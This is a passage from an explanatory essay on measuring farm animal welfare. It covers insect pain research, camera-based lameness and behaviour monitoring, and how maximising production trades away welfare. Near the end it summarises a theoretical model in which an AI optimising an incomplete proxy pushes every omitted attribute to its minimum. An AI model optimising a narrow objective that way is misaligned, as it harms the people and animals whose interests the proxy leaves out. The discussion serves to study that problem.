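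Direct evidence on black soldier fly larvae is only starting to appear. *Standardized Protocols for Global and Local Thermal Nociception in Black Soldier Fly*, a 2026 preprint, adapted two standard fruit fly tests. In the first, which is close to slow boiling, last-stage larvae began to thrash at 39.7°C, compared with 26.6°C for fruit fly larvae. In the second, the team touched larvae with a hot probe. The black soldier fly larvae reacted more often as the probe got hotter, and more than 95 percent reacted above 66°C. Fruit fly larvae instead switch sharply from ignoring the probe to reacting at about 52°C.

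These results are useful whatever larvae feel. Crowded larvae can produce enough heat to kill themselves, and farms now have some idea of the temperature at which they start struggling. But the experiment shows only nociception. The 13-degree gap is also a reason to be cautious about inferring one fly species' abilities from another's, and the scores for whole orders rely on such inferences. Fischer and colleagues suggest judging each trait by how it evolved. Nociceptive ion channels are ancient, and every insect studied so far has the genes for some of them, so it is reasonable to assume that mealworms do too. More complicated traits, which species may gain and lose more easily, need testing in the species in question or a close relative.

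A fly could in principle be sentient as an adult and not as a larva. Metamorphosis rebuilds much of the nervous system, and although the nociceptors survive, they lose their branches and grow new ones. If feelings exist to help an animal choose between risks and opportunities, a larva buried in its food may need them less than a foraging bee, because it has fewer choices to make. But it still has to move away from heat, and many larvae have to find food and avoid predators. Gibbons and colleagues found especially little evidence for juveniles, and there is almost none for mealworms. The obvious next step would be to run trade-off experiments on larvae, since these are the most informative experiments in adults.

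### What the New York Declaration says

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University, and several hundred researchers have since signed it. The signatories hold that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They also hold that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

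The declaration does not find that insects are conscious, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It gives no probability that they are, and it does not say how much their interests should count. The only action it calls for is considering risks to their welfare in light of the evidence. It is about conscious experience in general, not pain in particular, and it treats insects as one group, without distinguishing an adult bee from a mealworm.

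## What can cameras tell about an animal's welfare?

To learn whether a burn bothers a cricket, researchers film the cricket for ten minutes and someone scores the film. A farm with thousands of animals needs software that scores them without anyone watching. Companies now sell such software as welfare monitoring, mostly for cows and chickens. Better cameras and models improve most of the steps behind the score, but they help least with the last step, inferring how well an animal's life is going from how it looks or moves.

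### From pixels to a welfare claim

Suppose a camera films cows as they leave the milking parlour, and the farmer wants to know which of them are lame. Getting from the video to an answer takes five steps:

1. Detect the cow in each frame and draw a box or outline around her.
2. Track her from frame to frame, and perhaps work out which cow in the herd she is.
3. Extract a feature, such as the curve of her back or the length of her stride.
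4. Compare the feature with a reference, usually the scores that people gave to other cows.
5. Infer a state: that she is lame, and perhaps that she is in pain or that her welfare is poor.

*Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* (Szyc, Hebda and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects lameness from side-view video. The team filmed 832 cows in five Polish barns. One neural network found the cow and another located 22 points on her body. From those points, the software calculated the curve of the spine, the position of the head and the distances between the legs on the same side. A classifier was then trained to match these measurements to veterinary experts' grades. It distinguished healthy cows from lame ones with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent for the human experts. Both figures seem to exclude the hardest cases, grades 4 and 5 on the seven-point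 scale, because the team counted grades 1 to 3 as healthy and grades 6 and 7 as lame.

Barns are difficult places to film, which makes it hard for software to detect and track animals. *From Manual Observation to Automated Monitoring* (2026) describes an attempt to measure play in dairy calves on several farms. With overhead cameras the detection rate was only 25 percent, because the detector had been trained on pictures taken at eye level. Side-mounted cameras raised it to between 75 and 100 percent, but the software then lost calves that walked out of view or behind one another. It tracked them in 62 percent of frames on one farm and 30 percent on another. Cameras also drop frames, so the software had to read the time printed on the picture. It succeeded 99.8 percent of the time where the text was white on black, but only 3 percent of the time in one batch where the text lay directly over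 the video. *A Computer Vision Pipeline for Individual-Level Behavior Analysis* (2025) points out that pigs are hard to track because they look alike and spend much of the day behind fences, feeders and each other.

Even small errors at the third step can matter. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a model placed 89 percent of the points on the cow's body correctly but was less consistent along the back. An arched back is one of the main signs of lameness.

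The labels used to train and test these systems are often their weakest part. *Video-based Automatic Lameness Detection of Dairy Cows using Pose Estimation* (2024) notes that a classifier can only be as good as the human scores it learns from, and that researchers seldom report how reliable those scores are. *Direct Video-Based Spatiotemporal Deep Learning for Cattle Lameness Detection* (2025) used videos from YouTube and labelled each cow lame or normal according to the video's title and description. A model's accuracy against such labels measures how often it agrees with the uploaders' descriptions.

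### Lame cows on 46 farms

The strongest case for using cameras to measure welfare is lameness, which is common, usually comes from a painful foot, and can be checked by examining the foot. Hudson and colleagues put the usual estimates at 20 to 30 percent of cows in commercial herds. Without cameras, farmers typically estimate only a third or a quarter of the true number of lame cows in their herds, according to *Grazing Cow Behavior's Association with Mild and Moderate Lameness*.

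In September 2026 the British retailer Marks and Spencer announced that all 46 farms supplying its milk would use AI monitoring from CattleEye, a company in Belfast. M&S says the system tracks each cow's mobility, body condition, lying time, feeding time and social interactions, and produces a "cow comfort score". During trials, farmers used the data to change bedding, redesign some stalls and adjust feeding schedules so that cows spent less time standing. Independent vets will continue their visits. M&S also says the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor, but does not name the test. FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how many cows the system will cover.

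Researchers at the University of Liverpool have tested CattleEye's mobility score on working farms. A camera hangs above the exit from the milking parlour, and the software needs about two seconds of video. It recognizes the cow by her coat pattern and head shape, tracks points on her body, and scores her from 0 to 100. Each band of 25 points corresponds to a grade on the British scale, which runs from 0 (good mobility) to 3 (severely impaired). Cows graded 2 or 3 count as lame.

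*Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* (Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) compared 6,040 of these scores, averaged over a week, with a vet's scores for the same cows on three farms. The camera and the vet agreed on whether a cow was lame 87 percent of the time. But the vet graded only 12 percent of the records as lame, so software that labeled every cow as not lame would have agreed with the vet 88 percent of the time.

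Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 0 when two scorers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. Here chance alone would give about 77 percent agreement, and the kappa was 0.40. A second vet scored some of the same cows and agreed with the first vet hardly any better, with a kappa of 0.41. In an earlier study that Hudson and colleagues cite, kappas between human scorers ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, and training the scorers raised the average only from 0.48 to 0.52. Kappa tends to be low when few animals have the condition, so Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prefer Gwet's coefficient, which is 0.83 here. But Gwet's coefficient can be very high when nearly every cow is sound, even if the camera misses most of those that aren't.

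A more useful test is whether the camera detects foot lesions. The team had foot-trimming records for 84 cows. Based on the published percentages, 21 of them had potentially painful lesions. The camera had flagged 11 of those 21, and the vet 6. The camera also flagged 12 cows without such lesions, so 48 percent of the cows it flagged had them. The camera had the advantage of scoring cows at every milking, while the vet had a few seconds per cow once a week. Still, the camera found only five more of the affected cows than the vet did. CattleEye funded the study, took part in discussions of its design and approved the final text, but had no role in collecting or analysing the data.

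A larger study by an overlapping team, Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues' (2025) *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system*, found the camera slightly less accurate than the vets. It compared 40,116 pairs of scores from 11 British farms and found agreement (kappa) between 0.23 and 0.38. The camera flagged 53 percent of the cows with severe lesions and correctly passed 74 percent of the rest, compared with 60 and 78 percent for the vets. The camera did better than the vets only when the researchers combined 30 days of its scores and chose the best cut-off, and a cut-off chosen that way usually does somewhat worse on new cows.

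Independent figures from the United States are similar. In *Dairy cattle lameness scoring systems, measures of agreement and diagnostic test evaluation*, Poudel, Shepley and Cramer (2026) tested two unnamed commercial cameras against a human scorer. The cameras detected 47 and 51 percent of lame cows and correctly classified 79 percent of sound ones. They also agreed poorly with each other. They detected only 34 and 38 percent of severely lame cows. Poudel and colleagues report "near-perfect agreement" with the human scorer on severe lameness, with a Gwet's coefficient of about 0.97, but the coefficient is high because fewer than 3 cows in 100 were severely lame and the cameras and the scorer agreed about nearly all the others.

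Cameras seem better at detecting change. *Descriptive evaluation of a camera-based dairy cattle lameness detection technology* (Swartz, Shepley and colleagues, 2024), a study of three farms, found that median scores rose by 4 to 8 points in the four weeks before a trimmer recorded a lesion, compared with 1 point before a routine trim of a cow with no history of lesions. Siachos and colleagues found that the scores of cows with severe lesions diverged from those of other cows 23 days before trimming. Three weeks' warning of a painful foot would help the cow a good deal if somebody acted on it.

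So M&S's comparison with a trained assessor is roughly fair for mobility, though an assessor who glances at each cow once misses many painful feet. These studies did not test the comfort score, which combines lying, feeding and social behaviour. No physical examination, such as lifting a cow's foot to inspect it, would show whether that combination is right.

### Why half the alarms can be wrong

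Even a much better camera would raise many false alarms, because most cows are not lame. Suppose that 100 cows in a herd of 1,000 are lame. The camera has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning that it flags 80 of the 100 lame cows, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning that it correctly passes 810 of the 900 sound ones. It therefore flags the other 90 sound cows by mistake. Of its 170 alarms, only 80 are correct:

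80 / (80 + 90) = 47 percent.

The share of a camera's lameness alarms that are correct depends on how common lameness is in the herd. With the sensitivity and specificity that Poudel and colleagues measured, 89 percent of alarms would be correct if half the cows were lame, but only about 20 percent would be correct if 10 percent were lame.

False alarms are tolerable when checking takes little effort. A worker who lifts 170 feet to find 80 bad ones has done much better than one who lifts feet at random, though the 90 sound cows have suffered some handling. The 20 lame cows that the camera missed may be worse off than before if the farmer has stopped looking for lameness. *AI for One Welfare* (2025), a paper on the role of animal welfare scientists in developing these tools, warns that owners may rely on the monitoring and watch their animals less.

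Farmers can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second alarm before acting. If the errors on two days were independent, requiring an alarm on both days would leave 64 lame cows and 9 sound ones, so 88 percent of the alarms would be correct. But the farmer would miss 36 lame cows instead of 20. The errors are not independent, since a sound cow with an odd walk has it every day. CattleEye tries to deal with this by comparing each cow with her own past footage. Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm* explains that CattleEye also lets each farm choose the score at which a cow goes on the list for trimming. A busy farm has a reason to set that score high, because fewer cows would then need trimming.

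The errors also distort comparisons between farms, which matter to a retailer with 46 of them. With the same camera, a farm where 5 percent of cows are lame would appear to have 13.5 percent, and a farm with 20 percent would appear to have 24. A fourfold difference in lameness shrinks to less than twofold. There is a simple correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

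For the original herd, the formula gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10, which is correct. But it works only if someone has measured the camera's sensitivity and specificity in similar conditions, because both vary with the light, the dirt on the lens and the breed of cow.

### Testing on unfamiliar animals and farms

Many published accuracy figures come from tests that are easier than working on a new farm. If a model is trained on one photograph of a cow and tested on another, it may recognize the cow rather than her lameness. For this reason, *Evaluating transfer learning strategies for improving dairy cattle body weight prediction* (2026) kept every image of a test animal out of the training data, and warns that splitting the data image by image makes predictions look too accurate. Testing on animals left out of training is also the standard in research on horses' faces,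 according to *Automated recognition of emotional states of horses from facial expressions*. One horse model that reached 88 percent accuracy at telling pain from no pain had not passed such a test.

Testing a model on farms left out of its training is stricter still. Szyc and colleagues held back one video at a time, so their model had always seen other cows from the same barn, in the same light and from a similar angle. The review by Hudson and colleagues covers 43 studies and gives accuracies from 70 to 98 percent in its abstract, but includes higher figures in the details. One system that combined cows' faces with motion sensors reached 99.55 percent, on six cows over 21 days. Another project used routine sensor and milking data from ten farms to find mild lameness, and reached 75 percent. The two systems used different data and did different jobs, so testing on more farms doesn't explain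 the whole gap, but 75 percent is closer to what a farmer should expect.

### Broiler flocks as moving patterns

Software cannot easily follow one chicken among 19,000, so the main method for broilers (chickens raised for meat) is optical flow, which measures how patches of light and dark shift between video frames. The software doesn't have to track individual birds or even recognize a chicken.

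Donnelly, Ellwood and colleagues (2026), in *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion*, describe the calculation. Ceiling cameras filmed flocks on a farm in the south-eastern United States. The software divided each frame into 1,200 small blocks and estimated the speed of movement in each block four times a second. If *v* is the speed in a block, *m* is the average over all *n* blocks and *s* is the standard deviation, then the software computes:

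- mean: *m* = Σ*v* / *n*
- variance: *s*² = Σ(*v* − *m*)² / *n*
- skew: Σ((*v* − *m*) / *s*)³ / *n*
- kurtosis: Σ((*v* − *m*) / *s*)⁴ / *n*

The mean measures how much the flock moves overall, and the variance measures how uneven the movement is. Skew and kurtosis show whether a few fast blocks stand out from a still background. If 10 percent of the blocks contain a walking bird, all the birds walk at the same speed, and nothing else moves, the skew is 2.7 and the kurtosis about 8. If only 2 percent of the blocks do, the skew rises to 6.9 and the kurtosis to 48. High values therefore suggest a flock in which most birds sit and few walk.

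Marian Stamp Dawkins of Oxford, who developed the method with colleagues, compared these statistics with gait scores, which a person assigns by watching a sample of birds and grading how badly each one walks. Flocks that move more have better average gait, according to *Active walking in broiler chickens*. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* gives the correlations with poor gait as 0.42 for skew and 0.48 for kurtosis. Squaring these correlations shows that each statistic accounts for roughly a fifth of the differences in gait between flocks. The correlations with hock burn, a skin lesion that birds get from sitting on wet litter, were somewhat stronger, at 0.57 and 0.56.

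In the 34 flocks that Donnelly and colleagues studied, higher skew and kurtosis were associated with higher mortality, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 respectively. They did not measure gait. The flocks were all of one breed and from one farm, which changed the lighting and the number of shelters during the study, so the camera measurements may partly reflect those changes. The team also lost data to technical faults; four houses over 12 production cycles could have supplied up to 48 flocks.

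Critics object that only individual birds have feelings, not flocks. *Groups and Individuals* answers that a flock-level alarm can send a worker to look at the birds in a house that has a problem. That is a reasonable defence of optical flow as an alarm, but not as a measure of each bird's welfare. If 1 percent of the birds in a house, nearly 190, could barely walk, they would hardly affect any of the four statistics. The two cameras in each house also covered only about 1 percent of the floor, judging by their field of view, so they would never record lame birds that stay by the wall.

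Sound monitoring can cover a whole poultry house. Noble Foods, a British egg company, is running a two-year trial, nicknamed the "Happy-o-Meter", to test whether microphones can pick up early signs of trouble in laying hens at one free-range farm and one barn site. FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026) reports that the partners are still trying to establish whether the system gives reliable information.

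Schlegel-Pape, Opitz and colleagues, in *Recognizing stressed chicken signs*, built models that distinguished stressed chickens from unstressed ones in single pictures about as accurately as people using an expert scale. The models and the people relied on different features of the birds. Matching human accuracy doesn't show whether the models found real signs of stress that experts overlook or learned something about the pictures that happens to go with stress.

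### Pig postures and pig faces

Cameras are fairly good at the simple task of detecting posture. Software can classify pigs as lying or standing from overhead images, and one model identified fights with 97.2 percent accuracy, according to *Revolutionizing animal farming with artificial intelligence*. Cold pigs huddle, while hot pigs lie apart on their sides, so an image of a pen can show that the temperature setting is wrong for the pigs even when the thermometer is accurate. But a pig that lies still for most of the day may be content, ill or bored, and its posture alone won't show which.

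Facial expressions seem to show feelings more directly. Pigs in frightening situations widen their eyes, and ears held back may indicate fear, but *Measuring Farm Animal Emotions* cautions that researchers have not fully established which features go with which emotions. Pig faces are also hard to read because hair, dirt and poor light hide the details, according to *Low-Altitude UAV-Based Recognition of Porcine Facial Expressions for Early Health Monitoring*.

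The bigger problem is the labels that models learn from. The dataset in *Deep learning strategies with CReToNeXt-YOLOv5 for advanced pig face emotion detection* labels pigs as happy, angry, fearful or neutral. Its "happy" pigs have slightly closed eyes and a raised upper lip, usually while they are feeding. Its fearful pigs have often just lost a fight. People chose the labels based on both the pig's face and its situation. A model that reproduces them perfectly may only have learned to recognize when a pig is eating, which the labellers assumed meant it was happy.

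Unlike people, animals can't tell researchers how they feel. *Automated recognition of pain in cats* explains that researchers must therefore either rely on expert ratings, which makes the reasoning circular, or control the cause of the feeling. Controlling the cause is better. *Clinical interpretation of body language and behavioral modifications to recognize pain* reports an experiment in which researchers applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, to cows. Software identified the cows in mild pain with 82 percent accuracy from reduced rumination and restlessness. The same paper reports that a model using video of goats' faces distinguished animals in pain from those that weren't with only 60 percent accuracy. Painkillers provide a similar check. If a lame cow walks better after being given one, the limp was probably partly due to pain.

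These checks rely on the assumption that the animal can feel pain. Hardly anyone doubts that cows and pigs can, so a detector that responds when they are given capsaicin and stops responding after they are given a painkiller is probably detecting pain. There is no such agreement about insects.

### Counting larvae and sexing crickets

*Towards Machine Vision for Insect Welfare Monitoring and Behavioural Insights* (2022) reports two pilot experiments on farmed insects. In the first, researchers photographed black soldier fly larvae one at a time, just before pupation, from nine centimetres above. They used near-infrared light for half the pictures because the larvae avoid bright light. A small neural network then sorted the larvae by size, so that the large ones could be bred and the rest killed for protein. Its mean average precision, which reflects both how well it found the larvae and how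 well it classified them, was 0.87.

For the second experiment, a device in the roof of a cricket container in Calabar, Nigeria, took a picture every hour. The researchers marked 2,796 crickets in 100 of the pictures and trained one model to find crickets and another to sex them by the ovipositor, the adult female's long egg-laying tube. The first model scored 0.86 and the second 0.93 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false ones. The detector failed mostly when crickets hid under leaves or climbed over each other, and once it marked an object that wasn't a cricket. Crickets without a visible ovipositor could be males, young females or blurred adults, so the second model gives only an approximate sex ratio. All the test pictures came from the same container as the training pictures.

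Count, size and sex help a farmer, but none of them indicates welfare without further argument. A large larva has grown well, which is a sign of biological functioning but of little else. The paper proposes that later work calculate activity and the amount of food left. Hourly pictures are too far apart to show how insects move, although they could show that one has stayed in the same place. Developmental stage should be easier to detect, because black soldier fly larvae turn from cream to dark brown as they approach pupation. Software that detected the stage could at least avoid classifying the normal end of feeding as illness.

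The device also recorded temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, but the researchers had not yet analysed those data or used them to control anything. The paper suggests that software could spot an insect that has not moved for a long time, so that the farmer can remove it, or "dispose of the whole tray" if many have stopped moving. A pig farmer might also cull a sick animal, but only after someone had considered treating it. Here the monitoring would protect the colony but would not help the sick insect, except perhaps by shortening its illness.

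### Why survival is a poor guide for insects

Mortality is the most obvious indicator for a farm with millions of animals, but Barrett and Fischer (2023), in *Challenges in farmed insect welfare*, explain why it is harder to use for insects than for pigs. Unlike a dead pig, a dead insect may leave no body, because it has no bones and other insects in the container can eat it completely. A camera above the container would miss most deaths anyway, since larvae live buried in their feed. A farm can compare counts of its insects at the start and the end, but the black soldier fly factory described earlier only weighed its harvest.

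Even accurate counts would leave out most of what matters for welfare. Suppose 95 of every 100 larvae survive to harvest. That figure is the same whether the survivors had suitable warmth and food throughout or spent days close to the highest temperature they could bear, and whether the other five died quickly or slowly. Flies lay hundreds of eggs, and in the wild most of the young die, so a farm can easily beat the natural survival rate, and doing so doesn't show what its larvae go through. Survival is a poor guide to welfare in vertebrates too, since a count of surviving cows includes lame ones.

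The more animals a farm has, the more of them can fare badly without much effect on the average. Barrett and Fischer imagine a future plant that rears 15 trillion insects a year in conditions that suit the average insect. If 0.0001 percent of them fared badly, that would be 15 million animals. Individual insects differ in diet and behaviour, and strains on separate farms drift apart genetically within a few years, so a standard that suits one population may not suit another.

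It is risky to judge farmed insects by welfare indicators developed for other settings, species or life stages. Most studies use a few grams of insects in a laboratory, but overheating may occur only in the large, densely packed containers of a factory. Tools designed for pigs and chickens allow moderate changes in air temperature, but an insect's body temperature changes with the air around it. Larvae and adults of the same species have different needs, so an indicator for one may be meaningless for the other. New breeds could also be developed faster than researchers can study them. One team has genetically modified black soldier fly larvae to weigh nearly 300 percent more than normal, and nobody knows how that affects their welfare.

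Each of the other candidate indicators could reflect either a welfare problem or normal behaviour. Larvae may climb out of a container because it is too hot or wet, but black soldier fly larvae also crawl away from their food when they are ready to pupate. Larvae crowd together when they have too little space, but also when they feed. They may be more active because they are hot, hungry or feeding well, and less active because they are ill or about to moult. Researchers could resolve much of this ambiguity by changing the temperature, food or density and observing how the larvae respond. Such experiments could, for example, validate escape as a sign of overheating.

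It would not validate escape as a sign of suffering. Validating an indicator means checking it against an independent measure of what it is meant to show, and nobody has an independent measure of what a larva feels. The only available references are other behaviours, chemicals in the body and patterns of nerve activity, and each of these would need validating too. More data or a sharper camera could not solve this problem. An agreed theory of which nervous systems produce feelings would, but scientists would have to build it mainly on humans, who can report what they feel, and then argue that it extends to flies. In the meantime, an indicator can show that a larva avoids something, grows badly or dies, but how likely the larva is to suffer has to be judged separately, from the kind of evidence in the previous section.

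### Which kind of welfare each indicator measures

Sorting the indicators by the three conceptions of welfare shows how uneven the coverage is.

| Indicator | Biological functioning | Feelings | Natural behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow mobility score | Good for foot disease, with many misses | Fair, since the lesions hurt | Little |
| Optical flow in broilers | Fair for a flock's legs, skin and mortality | Indirect | Shows walking, but not foraging or dust-bathing |
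| Pig posture | Useful for heat, cold and illness | Indirect | Shows fighting and resting |
| Facial expression | Useful for some painful diseases | The most direct attempt, with weak references | None |
| Insect count and size | Fair for growth | None | None |
| Insect mortality | Good if somebody counts the dead | Weak | None |
| Insect escape, crowding and activity | Plausible but not validated | Nothing to check against | Possible, if researchers know what is normal |

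Cameras are best at measuring biological functioning, because their results can be checked against actual cases of disease and death. Farms already have most reason to look after this part of welfare, since it affects output. Cameras could also measure natural behaviour by counting how often a pig roots or a hen dust-bathes, and a person could check the count against the same video. But natural behaviour is neglected, because the count in a bare pen would be close to zero and few farms would pay for that measurement.

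Feelings are the hardest part of welfare to assess, even in well-studied animals. According to *AI for One Welfare*, current assessment protocols contain no validated indicators of emotional states. Experts also don't agree on how to combine indicators. Whoever designs a single comfort score has to decide how many hours of lying down make up for a sore foot, and that decision is usually hidden.

### Do multimodal language models help?

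Multimodal language models accept pictures as well as text, so a farm can use one to check a welfare indicator without training a special detector. Muyuan's workers already photograph sick pigs for such a model. *AI for One Welfare* tested a simple indicator, whether a cow is dirty. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the instructions from a standard welfare protocol and a few example pictures, then asked it ten times to judge eight pictures each of hind legs, hindquarters and udders. Half of the pictures showed dirty animals, so guessing would be right half the time. Even after the researchers removed everything from the pictures except the relevant body part, the model was right 71 percent of the time for hind legs, 62 percent for hindquarters and 52 percent for udders.

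It recognized every dirty hind leg but, based on the figures, it also appears to have classified about 58 percent of the clean ones as dirty. Brown coats may have caused these errors. *Generative AI Meets Animal Welfare* (Cetintav, Guven and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could name the emotions of pets in photographs. GPT-4 was moderately accurate across several species, and much more accurate on dogs after the researchers refined the instructions.

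Both models are now old, and current ones are far more capable. There seems to be no published test of a newer model on farm animals, but the best of them can probably tell a dirty leg from a brown one without difficulty. They should also work better in unfamiliar barns and from unfamiliar camera angles, where detectors trained on a few farms fail.

Vision-language models still leave us without a direct measure of an animal's feelings to check their answers against. A photograph of a dog doesn't record what the dog felt, so a model that names the "right" emotion has matched someone's opinion of the picture. These models learn from human writing about animals, which reflects our habit of reading a naturally upturned mouth as a smile, and they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. They are more promising for natural behaviour, because a model that can describe any video in words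 could report that a hen tried to dust-bathe on bare wire, even if nobody had built a detector for it.

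## Does maximizing production systematically trade away welfare?

Maximizing production trades away welfare in some farm decisions but not in others. Farms have a financial reason to keep animals alive and healthy, so software that maximized profit would protect their survival and health, but it may neglect their other needs. Companies that sell farm software tend to present profit and welfare as the same goal, while many critics of intensive farming hold that gains in output come at the animals' expense.

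### Where profit protects the animals

A farm gains by preventing death and disease, because dead animals earn nothing and sick ones cost money. Dawkins (2016), in *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, gives the example of a ten-house chicken farm that may rear over three million birds a year. Lowering mortality there by one percentage point would leave about 30,000 more birds to sell. Skin burns on the legs lower the price of a carcass, and in East Asia, where buyers pay well for chicken feet, ulcers remove much of their value. Treating a flock of sheep for footrot improves the ewes' condition and their lambs' growth. Gentler handling before slaughter can improve the meat.

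Most of these benefits come from better health. Dawkins, who developed the optical-flow method for chickens, defines good welfare as animals being healthy and having what they want. The financial case for giving animals what they want is weaker. A farm usually recovers the cost of treating an infected foot, but it may not recover the cost of giving its hens somewhere to dust-bathe. The case relies partly on contented animals having stronger immune systems and so falling ill less often, which Dawkins (2021), in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, presents as a hypothesis that needs testing. It also relies on customers paying more for better treatment, but she notes that many who promise to do so in surveys then buy the cheapest product.

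Dawkins accepts that production and welfare sometimes conflict. Chicken farms earn more per house when they keep more birds, and pig farms lose money when they give pigs more room. Decades of breeding cows for milk have brought more lameness, poorer fertility and shorter lives. She thinks better genetics, management and technology could reduce many of these conflicts.

### McInerney's curve

The agricultural economist John McInerney (2002) drew a curve showing how productivity and welfare can rise together at first and then conflict. It plots the welfare of a typical farmed animal against its productivity, starting at point A with a wild animal that nobody exploits. A farmer who feeds the animal, shelters it and treats its diseases raises both its productivity and its welfare, up to point B. Beyond B, the farmer can get more out of the animal only by controlling its life more tightly or pushing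 its body harder, so welfare falls as productivity rises. The curve falls more and more steeply until point C, where the animal can no longer survive the strain and the system collapses.

McInerney argues that if nobody valued welfare, it would make sense for farms to operate as close to C as they dared. The law stops them earlier, at a point he calls D, below which society considers the treatment cruel. Most farmers and consumers would choose somewhere between B and D, depending on how much they care about animals and how much they can afford to pay for food.

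McInerney calls the curve a conceptual framework and "not an empirically derived relationship". It has no units, so it can't show where a particular farm falls on it. Its vertical axis shows welfare as people perceive it, because McInerney thinks animals' interests affect farming only as far as people care about them. The curve also combines many aspects of welfare into one measure, although a single change can improve an animal's health while making its life duller.

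Still, if the last gains in productivity harm the animals most, giving up those gains should help the animals a lot and cost the farm little. Shop prices should rise by an even smaller percentage, because the farm's costs make up no more than half the price of milk or eggs, and less for processed food. A 10 percent rise in the cost of producing milk would add at most about 5 percent to its price in the shop.

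A later article, *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (McInerney, 2016), opens with the statement that improving welfare "has an inevitable economic cost". On McInerney's own curve, that is true only beyond B. A farm with coughing pigs and bad ventilation may well be to the left of B, where it can both improve welfare and make more money.

### Why a profitable barn is a crowded one

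A barn with one setting, the stocking density, shows why maximizing profit takes a farm past the point that is best for each animal. Suppose that a farm keeping *d* animals per square metre earns a margin of 2 − 0.08*d* euros on each one. An animal with plenty of room would earn nearly 2 euros. Each extra animal per square metre takes 8 cents off the margin of every animal there, because crowded animals grow less, fall ill more often and die more often. The profit per square metre is

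*P(d)* = *d*(2 − 0.08*d*) = 2*d* − 0.08*d*².

Profit per square metre peaks where its slope, 2 − 0.16*d*, is zero. At that point the density *d* is 12.5 animals per square metre and the profit is 12.5 euros, or 1 euro per animal. At a density of 8, each animal earns 1.36 euros, but the profit per square metre is 10.88 euros, 13 percent less than at the peak.

The optimizer crowds the animals even though the formula includes everything that crowding costs the farm. If the density rises from 8 to 9 animals per square metre, the new animal adds 1.28 euros of profit and the profit from the other eight falls by 64 cents in total, so the farm gains. If it rises from 12 to 13, the new animal adds 96 cents and the profit from the other twelve falls by 96 cents, so the farm gains nothing. An optimizer that maximizes profit per square metre keeps adding animals until the lost profit from the others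 cancels the gain from the new one.

The example also supports McInerney's point about small steps back. Profit changes little near its peak, so a farm that lowered its density from 12.5 to 11 would keep 12 percent fewer animals but lose only 1.4 percent of its profit. To go down to 8 without losing profit, it would need buyers to pay about 20 cents more per animal.

These numbers are invented, and the result assumes that the margin falls in a straight line, that the farm's sales don't affect the market price, and that each animal does better with more room, which isn't true of newly hatched chicks huddling for warmth. The example also leaves out the cost of the building. At 8 euros per square metre, the most profitable density would still be 12.5, but moving to 8 would cut the remaining profit from 4.50 to 2.88 euros, a fall of 36 percent. A farmer with a large loan on the barn would therefore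 lose a much larger share of profit than 13 percent by giving the animals more space.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Real optimizers control many settings that affect many things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of what happens when an objective covers only some of those things. In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes must satisfy a constraint *C* ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes.

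The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so it wouldn't yet have reached the best state for its proxy.

That may not be a disaster, because the minimum might be acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Roughly, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any level of utility, however low, there is a minimum so low that full optimization leaves the person below that level. This holds for any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it includes.

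A farm example with two attributes, profit (*p*) and welfare (*w*), shows how this works. The farm can reach any combination where *p*² + *w*² ≤ 100, and a person who cares about both has a utility of *p* + *w*. The farm starts at *p* = 5 and *w* = 8.66, for a total of 13.66. As the software raises profit, the total first rises to 14.14, where both are 7.07, and then falls. If welfare can go down to 0, the software stops at *p* = 10, and the total is 10. If the law sets a minimum of 6 for welfare, the software stops at *p* = 8, and the total is 14, higher than at the start. In this example, whether maximizing profit alone leaves the person better or worse off depends on the minimum set for welfare.

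The theorem's central assumption, that *C* rises with every attribute, often fails on farms. It implies that the robot can always gain a little profit by giving up a little welfare, or in McInerney's terms, that the farm is already past B. That is true of floor space but not of a respiratory infection, since letting pigs cough doesn't free anything the farm could turn into profit. The theorem is also about what the person loses. If a farmer cares only about profit, maximizing profit leaves out nothing the farmer cares about, and the loss falls on the animals and on other people who care about them.

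Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot could keep the attributes its objective omits at their current levels, or that the person could keep revising the objective as conditions change. Revision works only if the person notices the loss and the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond. Noticing the loss in time is hardest in breeding, where the harm may take several generations to appear.

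### Fast and slow chickens

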